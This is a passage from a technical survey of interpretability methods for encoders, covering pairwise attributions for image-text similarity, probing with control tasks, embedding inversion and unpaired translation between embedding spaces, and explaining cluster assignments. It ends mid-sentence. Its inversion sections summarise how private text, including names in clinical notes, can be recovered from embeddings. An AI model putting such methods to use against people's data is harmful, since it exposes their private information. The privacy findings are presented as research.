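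Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this with 120 such autoencoders on handwritten digits and 120 on dSprites, a set of simple generated shapes. For each autoencoder, they used gradients to make a separate attribution map for every output entry, then measured how strongly the maps correlated. If stronger disentanglement gave each entry its own part of the picture, the correlation should fall as $\beta$ rises. It fell slightly on the digits (a rank correlation of -0.15 with $\beta$) but rose on the shapes (0.43). The individual maps were also hard to read. In one model, an entry responded to the inside of a square in one picture and only to its edges in a similar one.

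They explain that different properties can depend on the same pixels. A square's edges show both its position and its size, so the maps for an entry that tracks only position and an entry that tracks only size will both highlight the edges. The two maps can look identical even if the disentanglement is perfect, because a feature attribution shows where the information comes from, not which property the encoder computes from it.

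## Explaining why two inputs are judged similar

A search engine typically turns the query and every document into vectors, then ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. CLIP scores a caption against a picture in the same way. To explain such a score, an analyst has to find which parts of one input matched which parts of the other. Attributing the similarity to one input while the other stays fixed, as COCOA does with its corpus, doesn't show which parts of the fixed input were matched.

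### Why scores for single features fall short

Suppose again that an encoder returns its two input features unchanged. The inputs are $a=(1,1)$ and $b=(1,0)$, and their similarity is $a\cdot b=a_1b_1+a_2b_2=1$. The two features of $a$ have the same value, but removing the first lowers the similarity to 0 and removing the second changes nothing. This difference comes entirely from $b$. If $b$ were $(0,1)$, the two scores would swap, although $a$ had not changed. Because the similarity is a sum of products, a feature of one input matters only through what it meets in the other, and the full explanation is a table of pairs:

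| | $b_1=1$ | $b_2=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1=1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2=1$ | 0 | 0 |

In this case the single-feature scores already suggest the right table. But if $b$ is $(1,1)$, all four features score 1, and they would still score 1 if the second input's encoder swapped its outputs, making the similarity $a_1b_2+a_2b_1$. Suppose the features of $a$ are a dog and a cat in a picture, and those of $b$ are the words "dog" and "cat". The original model matches the dog to "dog" and the swapped model matches it to "cat", but their single-feature scores are the same. Only their tables differ, with the 1s on the diagonal for the original model and off it for the swapped one.

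### From four queries to a table

Second-order attribution gives a score to each pair of features. The simplest version takes four queries per pair. If $a_{-i}$ is the first input without feature $i$ and $b_{-j}$ is the second without feature $j$, the interaction is

$$I_{ij}=\big[s(a,b)-s(a_{-i},b)\big]-\big[s(a,b_{-j})-s(a_{-i},b_{-j})\big].$$

The first bracket is what feature $i$ adds when $j$ is present, and the second is what it adds when $j$ is absent. For $a_1$ and $b_1$ this gives $(1-0)-(0-0)=1$. For $a_2$ and $b_1$ it gives $(1-1)-(0-0)=0$. The other two pairs also get 0.

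Like occlusion, this calculation can miss redundant features, such as two mentions of a dog in one caption. Shapley interactions deal with this by averaging the same difference over many choices of which other features are visible.

### FIxLIP: sampling both inputs at once

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, developed a method of this kind, FIxLIP, that needs only queries. It pools the picture's patches and the caption's tokens into one set of $n$ features. For each feature, it tosses a coin that leaves the feature visible with probability $p$, then measures the similarity $\nu(M)$ for the resulting set $M$ of visible features. After many such masks, it fits the model

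$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

by least squares. With unlimited samples, this is the same as minimising

$$\sum_{M}p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\big(\nu(M)-\hat\nu(M)\big)^2 .$$

Each $e_{ij}$ is the interaction of one pair, which may be a patch and a word, two patches, or two words. In the two-feature example the fit is perfect, with the coefficient for the pair $a_1,b_1$ equal to 1 and every other coefficient equal to 0.

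The fitted numbers are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which weight masks differently from Shapley interactions. For a feature with 50 others around it, the Shapley value gives the same total weight to every number of visible features from 0 to 50, so masks that leave almost nothing visible count as much in total as masks that leave half the features visible. With $p=0.7$, Banzhaf weights fall almost entirely on masks that leave between 25 and 45 of the 50 visible. Baniecki and colleagues prefer the Banzhaf weighting because a picture is unrecognisable without most of its patches, and a caption is ambiguous without most of its words. This reduces the problem of unnatural inputs but does not remove it, since a typical mask still hides 30% of the picture.

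However, Banzhaf values lack completeness, meaning that they need not sum to the total change in the score. Suppose three features together raise a score from 0 to 1, but any one or two of them leave it at 0. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. Its Banzhaf value is the probability that the other two are visible, which is 0.25 for $p=0.5$ and 0.49 for $p=0.7$, so the three values sum to 0.75 or 1.47 instead of 1.

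Banzhaf interactions take less computation because the coin tosses are independent. FIxLIP can mask the picture and the caption separately, encode each masked version once, and compute the similarity of every picture-caption pair. A thousand masked pictures and a thousand masked captions take 2,000 encoder runs and yield a million similarities. Using new masks for each similarity would yield only a thousand from the same number of runs. Nobody knows whether the Shapley weights can be split between the two inputs in this way.

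The million similarities give less information than a million independent ones would, because each masked picture appears in a thousand of them. According to the paper's variance bound, the estimate of the fitting error could in the worst case be as noisy as one from 500 independent samples. In practice, Baniecki and colleagues found that the model queries ran more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster. Their experiments used about 2.1 million similarities for each pair of picture and caption. Computing these takes at least 2,900 encoder runs, about as many as RELAX needs for one picture.

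FIxLIP hides words through the text encoder's attention mask, which a commercial API may not let users set. Deleting the words from the caption is a possible substitute.

### FIxLIP's results on MS COCO and ImageNet

On MS COCO, a collection of photographs with captions, Baniecki and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on both inputs at once. FIxLIP separated important from unimportant features better than the first-order methods, which score features individually. It also found features whose removal raised the similarity, which the gradient methods missed. Baniecki and colleagues also drew new random masks and checked how well each explanation predicted the ranking of the resulting similarities. The rank correlation for the competing methods was only about 0.5.

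FIxLIP has an advantage in the second test because it is fitted to predict the similarities of masked inputs, and the other methods are not. Each setting of $p$ also did best on masks drawn with the same $p$. A more informative result is that explanations fitted with $p=0.7$ predicted masks drawn with $p=0.3$ much better than the reverse. For CLIP, the test pairs were the 1,000 with the highest similarity in the collection, so the results show little about pairs that the model scores as dissimilar.

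The ImageNet test puts four labelled pictures in a grid and pairs the grid with the names of one to four of the objects. An explanation should give a positive score to each pair of a name and a patch of the named object, and a negative score to every other name-patch pair. The test result is the share of the total absolute score that has the right sign.

With one name, FIxLIP with $p=0.7$ scored 0.83 on a CLIP model that divides pictures into 7 by 7 patches. Ordinary Shapley values scored 0.70, and Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method that scores single features, scored 0.68. With four names, FIxLIP scored 0.85, Shapley values 0.37 and Grad-ECLIP 0.28. Each patch matches only one of the four names, so a single map of positive scores gets about 0.25 however well it locates the objects. The gap at four names therefore shows that single-feature scores are the wrong kind of explanation for this task,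 but it doesn't measure how good they are otherwise, so the results for one name are a fairer comparison.

The weights made little difference, since FIxLIP with Shapley interactions scored 0.83 and 0.86. On this test, the reasons to use Banzhaf interactions are that they need less computation and give control over masking, not that they produce better explanations.

Pairwise interactions can also reveal odd matches. For one picture, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch showing the printed word "dollar". A saliency map could have highlighted that patch, but it would not have shown which word the patch matched.

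### Methods that need the encoder's internals

Integrated Jacobians extend integrated gradients to two inputs. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derived them for sentence encoders, starting from a four-part difference like the one above but replacing each whole input with an uninformative reference, $r_a$ or $r_b$. This difference equals a double integral of the similarity's mixed derivatives. Because neither encoder sees the other's input, the integral splits into two parts, and the score for a pair is

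$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,\big(J_a^{\top}J_b\big)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j .$$

A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input number, and $J_a$ is the encoder's Jacobian averaged along the straight line from $r_a$ to $a$. If the encoder returns its input unchanged, both Jacobians are the identity matrix. With references of zero, $A_{ij}$ is then $a_ib_j$ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which matches the table for the first example.

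The scores sum to the similarity only if the references have zero similarity to everything. Möller and colleagues ensured this by shifting the embeddings, replacing the cosine with the dot product, and fine-tuning the model. The best adjusted model's correlation with human similarity ratings was 85.9 (out of 100), compared with 87.6 for its standard counterpart. However, the exact explanation describes the adjusted model rather than the one people were using.

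In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) left CLIP unadjusted and accepted interactions that add up only approximately to its similarity score. They used photographs in which people had marked the objects, and computed the interactions between each object's name in the caption and the picture's patches. In pictures with at least two different objects, the interaction between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and between a name and the other object it was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch therefore often lowers CLIP's similarity score instead of leaving it unchanged.

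The matching was much weaker for some objects. In a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset, an average of 92% of the positive score for "sheep" fell inside the marked box, but only 7% for "snowboard". When Moeller and colleagues sorted the worst cases in three models, about half came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, whose objects usually appear together.

These scores belong to patches and tokens near the end of each encoder, where every position already contains information from the others. A high score for the patch over a snowboard may therefore partly reflect the snow around it. Scoring the actual input is possible but takes a lot of computation. In one sentence encoder, 50 steps along the path were enough for an error of 0.005 at layer 9, but layers nearer the input had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps.

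BiLRP produces a similar table by a different method. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) bases it on layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a model's output and divides it among the neurons of each layer. BiLRP starts from the dot product and divides it among pairs of neurons, one for each input. It then divides each pair's share among pairs in the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches pairs of input features. In practice, software can propagate each embedding entry separately through both encoders and multiply the two resulting matrices. Researchers have since used BiLRP to find irrelevant cues in medical and image encoders.

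Both methods need about two backward passes per embedding entry, or 1,024 for a 512-entry embedding. Integrated Jacobians repeat these passes at every step of the path.

How these methods compare with query-based ones depends on the test. Moeller and colleagues ran a deletion test, in which lower scores are better, on the image patches while leaving the caption intact. On the original CLIP, integrated Jacobians scored 16.3 and a random order scored 20.5. InteractionLIME, an older query-based method that fits a simple model to masked pairs, was hardly better than random at 20.3, though it did well on words. Its code was unavailable, so they wrote their own version. In the FIxLIP paper's test, which removes features from both inputs together, integrated Jacobians ranked the features poorly. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because the method scores only pairs with one feature from each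 input, leaving out single features and pairs within one input.

### Turning single scores into pairs

A newer approach reuses existing first-order methods. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, treat the score of one feature as a new explanation target and attribute it to the other features. If $\phi_i(S)$ is the score of feature $i$ when only the features in $S$ are visible, the influence of feature $j$ on it is the average of

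$$\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})$$

over sets $S$ of other features, with Shapley weights. Feature $i$ stays visible throughout. In the first example, the occlusion score of $a_1$ is 1 when $b_1$ is visible and 0 when it is not, so the whole score comes from $b_1$. In general, these influences and the score that feature $i$ gets on its own add up to its original score.

For CLIP, the procedure hides each subset of the caption's words and makes a new saliency map each time. The table compares results on a version of the four-picture test, using a CLIP model with 14 by 14 patches.

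| Method | Access | One name | Four names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | Gradients | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP, turned into pairs | Gradients | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Attention map | Attention weights, gradients | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Attention map, turned into pairs | Attention weights, gradients | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| FIxLIP | Queries | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Jacobians | Gradients | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The ranking changes with the encoder. With large patches and one name, FIxLIP scored 0.87 on SigLIP-2, a newer image-text model, and the converted attention map scored 0.57.

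In the Metagame paper, Baniecki and colleagues report that the conversion takes about as long as the first-order methods, while FIxLIP and integrated Jacobians take much longer. They give no timings, and their test captions were very short. Each subset of words needs its own map, so four words need 16 maps, ten need 1,024, and thirty need over a billion. Longer texts therefore require sampling.

All the conversions in the table need access to the model's internals. Someone who can only query the model could convert Shapley values instead, but the paper proves that the result is exactly half the Shapley–Taylor interaction, an existing score, so the conversion adds little that is new.

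### Similarity between texts

For texts, some developers avoid the problem by building a similarity that is easier to read. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, survey these designs alongside attribution methods. ColBERT, a search model, keeps one vector per token instead of one per text. It finds the best match in the document for each query token and adds up the matches:

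$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y)=\sum_{t\in x}\max_{u\in y}\ \langle q_t,c_u\rangle,$$

where $q_t$ and $c_u$ are the token vectors of the query and the document. The matched pairs account for the whole score. But the vector at the position of "bank" has absorbed information from the rest of the sentence, so the match may depend on other words. Opitz and colleagues warn that such alignments can be misleading for this reason.

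Other designs divide the embedding into parts with assigned meanings. S3BERT, for example, gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, and the parts show that the shared concepts raise this score while the different quantities lower it. Someone has to choose the meanings and train the model on them, so this approach doesn't help a customer who rents a finished encoder.

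The survey's attribution methods, integrated Jacobians and BiLRP, also need access to the model's internals. FIxLIP's formula does not require one input to be a picture, so the same procedure could score pairs of words in two texts, although Baniecki and colleagues tested it only on pictures with captions.

Carefully constructed texts are a simpler option for outsiders. Opitz and colleagues describe a study by Weller and others in which search models ranked documents that differed only by a negation. Most of the models did no better than random ranking. Nikolaev and Padó built sentences with controlled structures and found that sharing the nouns for the participants affected similarity more than sharing predicates did. Such experiments cannot explain an arbitrary pair of texts, but outsiders can use them to test a suspicion about the model with few queries and no artificial masks.

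### Whether people can read the result

The number of pairs between two inputs is the product of their lengths. A picture with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 5,880 pairs between them, or 25,425 counting pairs within each input. Two 1,000-token documents have a million pairs between them. FIxLIP reduces the number by first scoring single features and then estimating interactions only among, say, the top 72, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This can miss a pair whose features score low individually.

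Showing only the largest scores is also risky. Möller and colleagues sorted the token pairs of 1,000 sentence comparisons by absolute score. The top 5% added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because large positive and negative scores often cancel. To bring the standard deviation below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of the pairs, or 312 of the 400 pairs for two sentences of 20 tokens each.

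A reader can instead select one word and sum its scores at each patch to make a heat map. This works well for a specific question, such as what in the picture matched "surfboard", but the reader has to know which word to select.

There is little evidence on whether people benefit from these explanations. In the FIxLIP paper, Baniecki and colleagues cite user studies by Liang and others as showing that people need pairwise explanations to understand complex models of this kind, but leave the usability of their own method to future research. The Metagame paper acknowledges that scoring pairs adds to the user's "cognitive burden". Opitz and colleagues suggest that token-level explanations for long documents may themselves need explaining.

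## Finding out what information a representation contains

Attributions explain one output, or one pair of outputs, at a time. An analyst can learn what an encoder retains about its inputs in general by training a second model on many of the encoder's representations. The second model may predict a property of the input, reconstruct the input, or translate the representation into another encoder's space.

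### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a known property from a representation. The analyst labels some inputs, queries the encoder for their representations, trains the classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. The property can be anything that someone can label, such as a word's part of speech, a patient's diagnosis or a taxi's location. A linear probe computes

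$$\hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b),$$

where $h$ is the representation, training sets the numbers in $A$ and $b$, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The encoder itself stays unchanged, so the method needs only queries and labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it as a prominent way of analysing language models, though one with known limitations. Many studies apply it to a model's inner layers, which an outsider usually cannot read.

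High accuracy shows that the probe can extract the property, but the property may have little effect on anything the representation is used for. Suppose an encoder returns $(x_1,\,0.01x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 or -1. A linear probe can predict $x_2$ with 100% accuracy by scaling up the second coordinate. But in the dot product of two representations, the first coordinate contributes 1 or -1 and the second only 0.0001 or -0.0001, so $x_2$ has almost no effect on similarity scores. To find out whether a property matters for a particular use, an analyst has to change the property and see whether the result changes.

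A probe may also score highly because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation preserves its input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. In this sense, even a plain text file "contains" every word's part of speech, since a large network could learn to work it out from the spelling and context. An encoder cannot add information about an input that the input lacks. A probe measures how easily a certain kind of classifier can extract the property with a certain amount of training data.

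### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the probe a second task that it can learn only by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random. Every occurrence of the word then has that tag, whatever the context, so a probe must recognise the word and remember its tag. They define

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

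They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good if judged only by accuracy. But the largest one also got 92.8% of the arbitrary tags right, so its 97.3% on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it slightly reduced the largest probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

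The most selective probe is not always the best choice. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9% at predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, while a simpler probe scored 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang think the simpler probe misses some information about sentence structure. That is plausible, but the larger probe's selectivity was only 1.9, so memorisation is hard to rule out.

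Two representations can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe tagged words with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The probe still scored 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6, when a network with random weights replaced ELMo's trained layers. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use a word's identity as a clue, and that this identity is harder to read from the second layer.

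If they are right, accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but another of the study's tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks hardly resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it a single tag, and the best model for such a task only memorises each word's tag.

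Control tasks remain in use despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on models' internals, presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which studies internal activations, refines the method by comparing its probes with both random labels and random directions. It also takes into account how widely each control's results vary, since a gap of five points means little if the control scores vary by ten.

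### Reconstructing the input

Inversion trains a model to reconstruct the whole input from its representation, so it doesn't require choosing a property to look for. If the reconstruction is exact, the representation retains every property someone could label in that input.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that short texts can be recovered from their embeddings. They trained one model on millions of texts and their embeddings to make a first guess, and a second model to correct it. In each round, the system embeds the current guess, compares the result with the target embedding, and revises the text to bring the two embeddings closer. The method needs many queries to the encoder but not its gradients.

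With GTR-base, a public text encoder, the system recovered 92.0% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. With an OpenAI encoder available only through an API, it recovered 60.9% of web passages of about the same length, but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens. A lack of room in the vector is unlikely to explain the drop. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, specifying 32 tokens takes at most 480 bits, and specifying 81 takes about 1,200. GTR-base returns 768 numbers, which hold 12,288 bits at 16 bits each.

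A failed reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the representation lacks the information. In the GTR test, the first guess never matched the text exactly, although the full procedure recovered 92% of texts from the same vectors. In another experiment, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0% of texts when the system could embed its guesses and 4.2% when it could not. Embedding the guesses helped the system extract information that the vector already contained.

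Encoders can also retain details that a search engine would rarely need. Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of full names from embeddings of clinical notes, but only 26% of the notes exactly. The notes were cut to 32 tokens and contained invented patient names. In another test, they added random noise to the embeddings. At one noise level, search quality fell by about 2%, while the score for the reconstructed wording fell to 13% of its original value. This suggests that wording depends on finer differences between vectors than search does. However, the noisy embeddings may still have contained the information, because the inversion model had learned only from clean ones.

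Recovery rates depend on the procedure and the texts as much as on the encoder, so the original rates are a poor guide to other settings. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the same approach to newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of code snippets, ignoring differences in capitalisation. With GTR-base, they recovered only 6.0% to 14.8%, compared with 92.0% of passages in the earlier study. The texts and training were different, and they allowed five rounds of correction instead of 50.

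Recovery also depends on what the reconstruction model has already learned about language. Many health questions begin with a stock phrase such as "What are the symptoms of", so a model that extracts the name of the disease can often fill in the rest. Paraphrasing the general instructions lowered the recovery rate for text-embedding-3-small from 24.5% to 19.8%, perhaps partly because the new wording was less familiar. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they did not run the same model with shuffled embeddings or with none. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of each text came from the embedding. A model with no information about the individual texts could not have reproduced 47% of them unless many were identical, but it could have supplied many of the words.

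### Fewer matched pairs

Recent methods need far fewer pairs of texts and embeddings from the encoder under study. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) trained a reconstruction model on an encoder of their own, then used up to 1,000 pairs to fit a linear map from the studied encoder's embedding space to that of their own encoder. They scored the reconstructed texts with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 pairs, the scores ranged from 38 to 46 across six encoders, including two from OpenAI. The reconstruction model scored only 54 on embeddings from its own encoder, so the linear map lost surprisingly little.

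Chen and colleagues also gave the model random vectors, which scored 7. Like a control task, this baseline shows what fluent text can score with no information about the input. A single matched pair was enough for what they call a partially successful reconstruction, but its score was about 10, only about 3 points above the baseline.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) collects no pairs in advance. A language model proposes wordings, and the method queries the encoder to find which ones bring the embedding closer to the target. For four encoders, ROUGE-L was between 19 and 26 on web passages and between 17 and 26 on medical texts, which indicates partial recovery, well short of the exact wording. ALGEN scored only 14 to 16 on the same tests after fitting its map on a different kind of text, so the map that worked well in its own study may not carry over to new subject matter.

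A reconstruction method that starts without matched pairs of inputs and vectors may still need access to the encoder, and each query to the encoder creates a pair. According to an overview in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every reconstruction method it covers needs either the encoder or a set of matched pairs. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) removes the repeated queries from the reconstruction step, so the finished model needs only the vector.

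### Translating between encoders

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, consider a harder case, in which the analyst has a large collection of vectors from an unknown encoder but doesn't have the corresponding texts and can't query the encoder. They assume that the vectors represent English text and that the analyst can query some other text encoder. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from the unknown encoder's space into the other encoder's space without any matched pairs.

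To see why this might work, suppose that three texts form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 in one encoder's space, and that the other encoder produces a rotated copy. We can match the corners without labels because the sides have different lengths. If the triangle were equilateral, several matches would fit equally well. Translation without pairs therefore requires the two spaces to have similar shapes that are irregular enough to allow only one sensible match.

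Vec2vec consists of a translator $F_1$ from the first space to the second and a translator $F_2$ back again, with a shared space in between. During training, other networks try to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translators adjust until this becomes difficult. That is not sufficient, because a translator that exchanged all the texts about dogs with texts about cats could still produce a realistic collection. A second objective requires a vector to survive the round trip:

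$$\mathbb{E}_x\lVert F_2(F_1(x))-x\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_y\lVert F_1(F_2(y))-y\rVert^2 .$$

A translation that swapped dogs and cats would also pass this test if $F_2$ reversed the swap. Vec2vec therefore also penalises translations that change the similarities between vectors. Removing just this penalty, just the round-trip objective or just the comparison in the shared space reduced one translator's accuracy from 91% to zero.

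Accuracy here means how often a translated vector lies closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others. For pairs of five text encoders, on texts like those in training, vec2vec's accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%. Three of the encoders were derived from the same earlier model, BERT, and between these the untranslated vectors already matched at least 99% of the time. Pairs with different origins are therefore a better test of translation. For those pairs, accuracy was zero without translation and at least 82% with vec2vec.

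The average cosine similarity to the correct target was between 0.74 and 0.92, but high similarity doesn't guarantee accurate matching, because in some spaces a vector can be close to nearly all the others. For one pair of encoders, vec2vec reached a similarity of 0.87 with 93% accuracy, while a standard matching method reached 0.85 with 0% accuracy.

Results were much weaker further from the training data. On medical records, accuracy for pairs of encoders with different origins fell to between 1% and 60%, still far above chance. For the same pairs, Jha and colleagues found a correct disease description among the ten nearest to the translated record for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% or more when they used the record's true embedding. Translations into the space of CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions, were correct at most 35% of the time.

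Training was also unreliable. For encoders with different origins, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, and the main results come from the best of several attempts. The method needs a lot of data as well. In one test, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder but only 1% with 10,000.

### Whether encoders share a structure

In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable models converge on a common representation of the world. Jha and colleagues see their results as support for a stronger form of it, which adds that if two models have the same kind of data and objective, it is possible to learn to translate between their representations without matched pairs.

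The translations find the right vector among 8,192 too often for this to be luck, which shows that these encoders arrange English text in similar ways. But the encoders were trained on text with similar objectives, and this alone might produce similar arrangements, whether or not they reflect the world. Translation also doesn't give the axes of the shared space any meaning.

Studies that measure similarity directly suggest a more limited kind of agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures rise with model size even when the representations have not become more alike. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the score expected from random matching, most of the apparent agreement in overall structure disappeared. Representations from models of different kinds of data still matched in which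 inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that larger models may offer more opportunities for accidental agreement.

Agreement is also weaker between models of pictures and models of text. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that this agreement persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but remains well below the agreement between two models of the same kind of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the models converge to. Proofs that two representations must match all rely on specific assumptions about the models and their training.

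### Properties nobody has labelled

Inversion and translation need no labels, but someone still has to decide what to look for in the text or new vector they return. To train a probe, someone has to make that decision first, because it determines the labels. For example, a probe for the topic of a text will not reveal that an encoder separates British from American spelling, and nobody will label texts by spelling unless they already suspect that it matters.

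Listing more properties is only a partial solution. Some developers build embeddings from the answers to preset questions, such as whether a text is about sports. Opitz and colleagues report that these embeddings do not yet seem to perform as well as ordinary ones, probably because it is hard to find a set of questions that works for texts in general. An analyst choosing which probes to train faces the same difficulty, and high accuracy on every probe would not show that the list of properties was complete.

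## Explaining cluster assignments

Unlike a probe, a clustering algorithm groups data without anyone choosing a property in advance. But it labels the groups with arbitrary numbers, so the analyst has to work out afterwards what the members of each group have in common.

Most methods for explaining cluster assignments start from a table of data points and their cluster numbers. The table is usually the training data, which query access alone would not provide. But the analyst often cannot query the clustering for new points. *GALACTIC* (2026), which explains clusterings of time series, points out that many algorithms, particularly spectral and graph-based ones, cannot assign a new point without rerunning on the whole dataset.

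### Training a classifier on the cluster numbers

A common approach treats the cluster numbers as labels. The analyst trains an ordinary classifier to predict them from the features, then explains this classifier, the surrogate, in place of the clustering. In GALACTIC's version, training maximises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log g_{k_i}(x_i),$$

where $k_i$ is the cluster of point $x_i$ and $g_k(x)$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to cluster $k$. The surrogate accepts any input and returns probabilities, so the analyst now has an explanation target, such as the probability of cluster 3. Shapley values then give each feature a score for each data point. Averaging the sizes of these scores over a cluster's members ranks the features for the whole cluster.

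The scores explain the surrogate, so they are informative about the clustering only where the two agree. Agreement is usually measured as the share of all points that both assign to the same cluster, which can be high even when the surrogate misses a small cluster entirely. If one cluster has 950 points and another has 50, a surrogate that assigns every point to the larger cluster agrees with the clustering 95% of the time but gets every point in the smaller one wrong. It is safer to measure agreement separately for each cluster, on points left out of the surrogate's training.

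Even then, the check covers only real data points. Shapley values also depend on the surrogate's outputs for artificial mixtures of features. If the clustering can't assign new points, those mixtures have no correct cluster assignment.

Even with a perfect surrogate, single-feature scores don't show how features combine, as was also true for similarity. Suppose two features are each 1 or -1, all four combinations are equally common, and a cluster contains the points whose features are equal. The surrogate gives the point $(1,1)$ a probability of 1, compared with an average of 0.5. Knowing only one feature leaves the probability at 0.5, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25. If the cluster instead contained the points whose features differ, both features of $(1,-1)$ would also get 0.25.

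In *Beyond Feature Importance*, Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026) tested whether common methods recover such patterns. They generated 120 datasets, each representing one cluster of 500 points with 10 to 100 features. In 80% of the points, they imposed a pattern on two to four features, such as high values or a correlation. They then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to recognise the cluster. They ranked the features by permutation importance, which measures how much the accuracy falls when one feature's values are shuffled among the points. They did not test Shapley values, but permutation importance also gives one number per feature.

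They compared the surrogate with principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks features by their weight in the directions along which the data vary most. The table shows the average share of a pattern's features that each method placed at the top of its ranking.

| Pattern | Random forest | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Two features with high values | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two features with low values | 0.95 | 0.05 |
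| Two positively correlated features | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Three negatively correlated features | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Two high features and two low ones | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The surrogate nearly always found the right features, even among 100, while PCA got worse as the number of features grew. PCA's result for low values is odd because reversing a feature's sign does not change the size of its weight, so mirrored high and low patterns should score the same. The gap between them may have more to do with how the datasets were made than with PCA.

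However, finding the features did not reveal the pattern. When the pattern had two high features and two low ones, its weakest feature scored on average only 0.0012 above the strongest irrelevant one. Someone who did not already know that the pattern had four features could not have told from the scores which features belonged to it. Connor and colleagues also applied LIME to the surrogate, which gave conditions on single features. For two positively correlated features, its two strongest conditions were that each feature was low, and its output did not show the correlation. None of the three methods reliably recovered whole patterns, even though the clusters were artificial and had only one pattern each.

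### Short rules

A rule describes a group more directly. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) presents a system that takes the original table and each row's cluster number and returns several rules for each cluster. In a dataset about people's incomes, for example, one rule was "age between 16 and 35, and education level between 4 and 13". It held for 92% of the cluster's members, and 4% of the people who fit the rule belonged to other clusters.

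Cluster-Explorer judges a rule by three measures. If $E$ is the set of points that satisfy the rule and $c$ is the set of points in the cluster,

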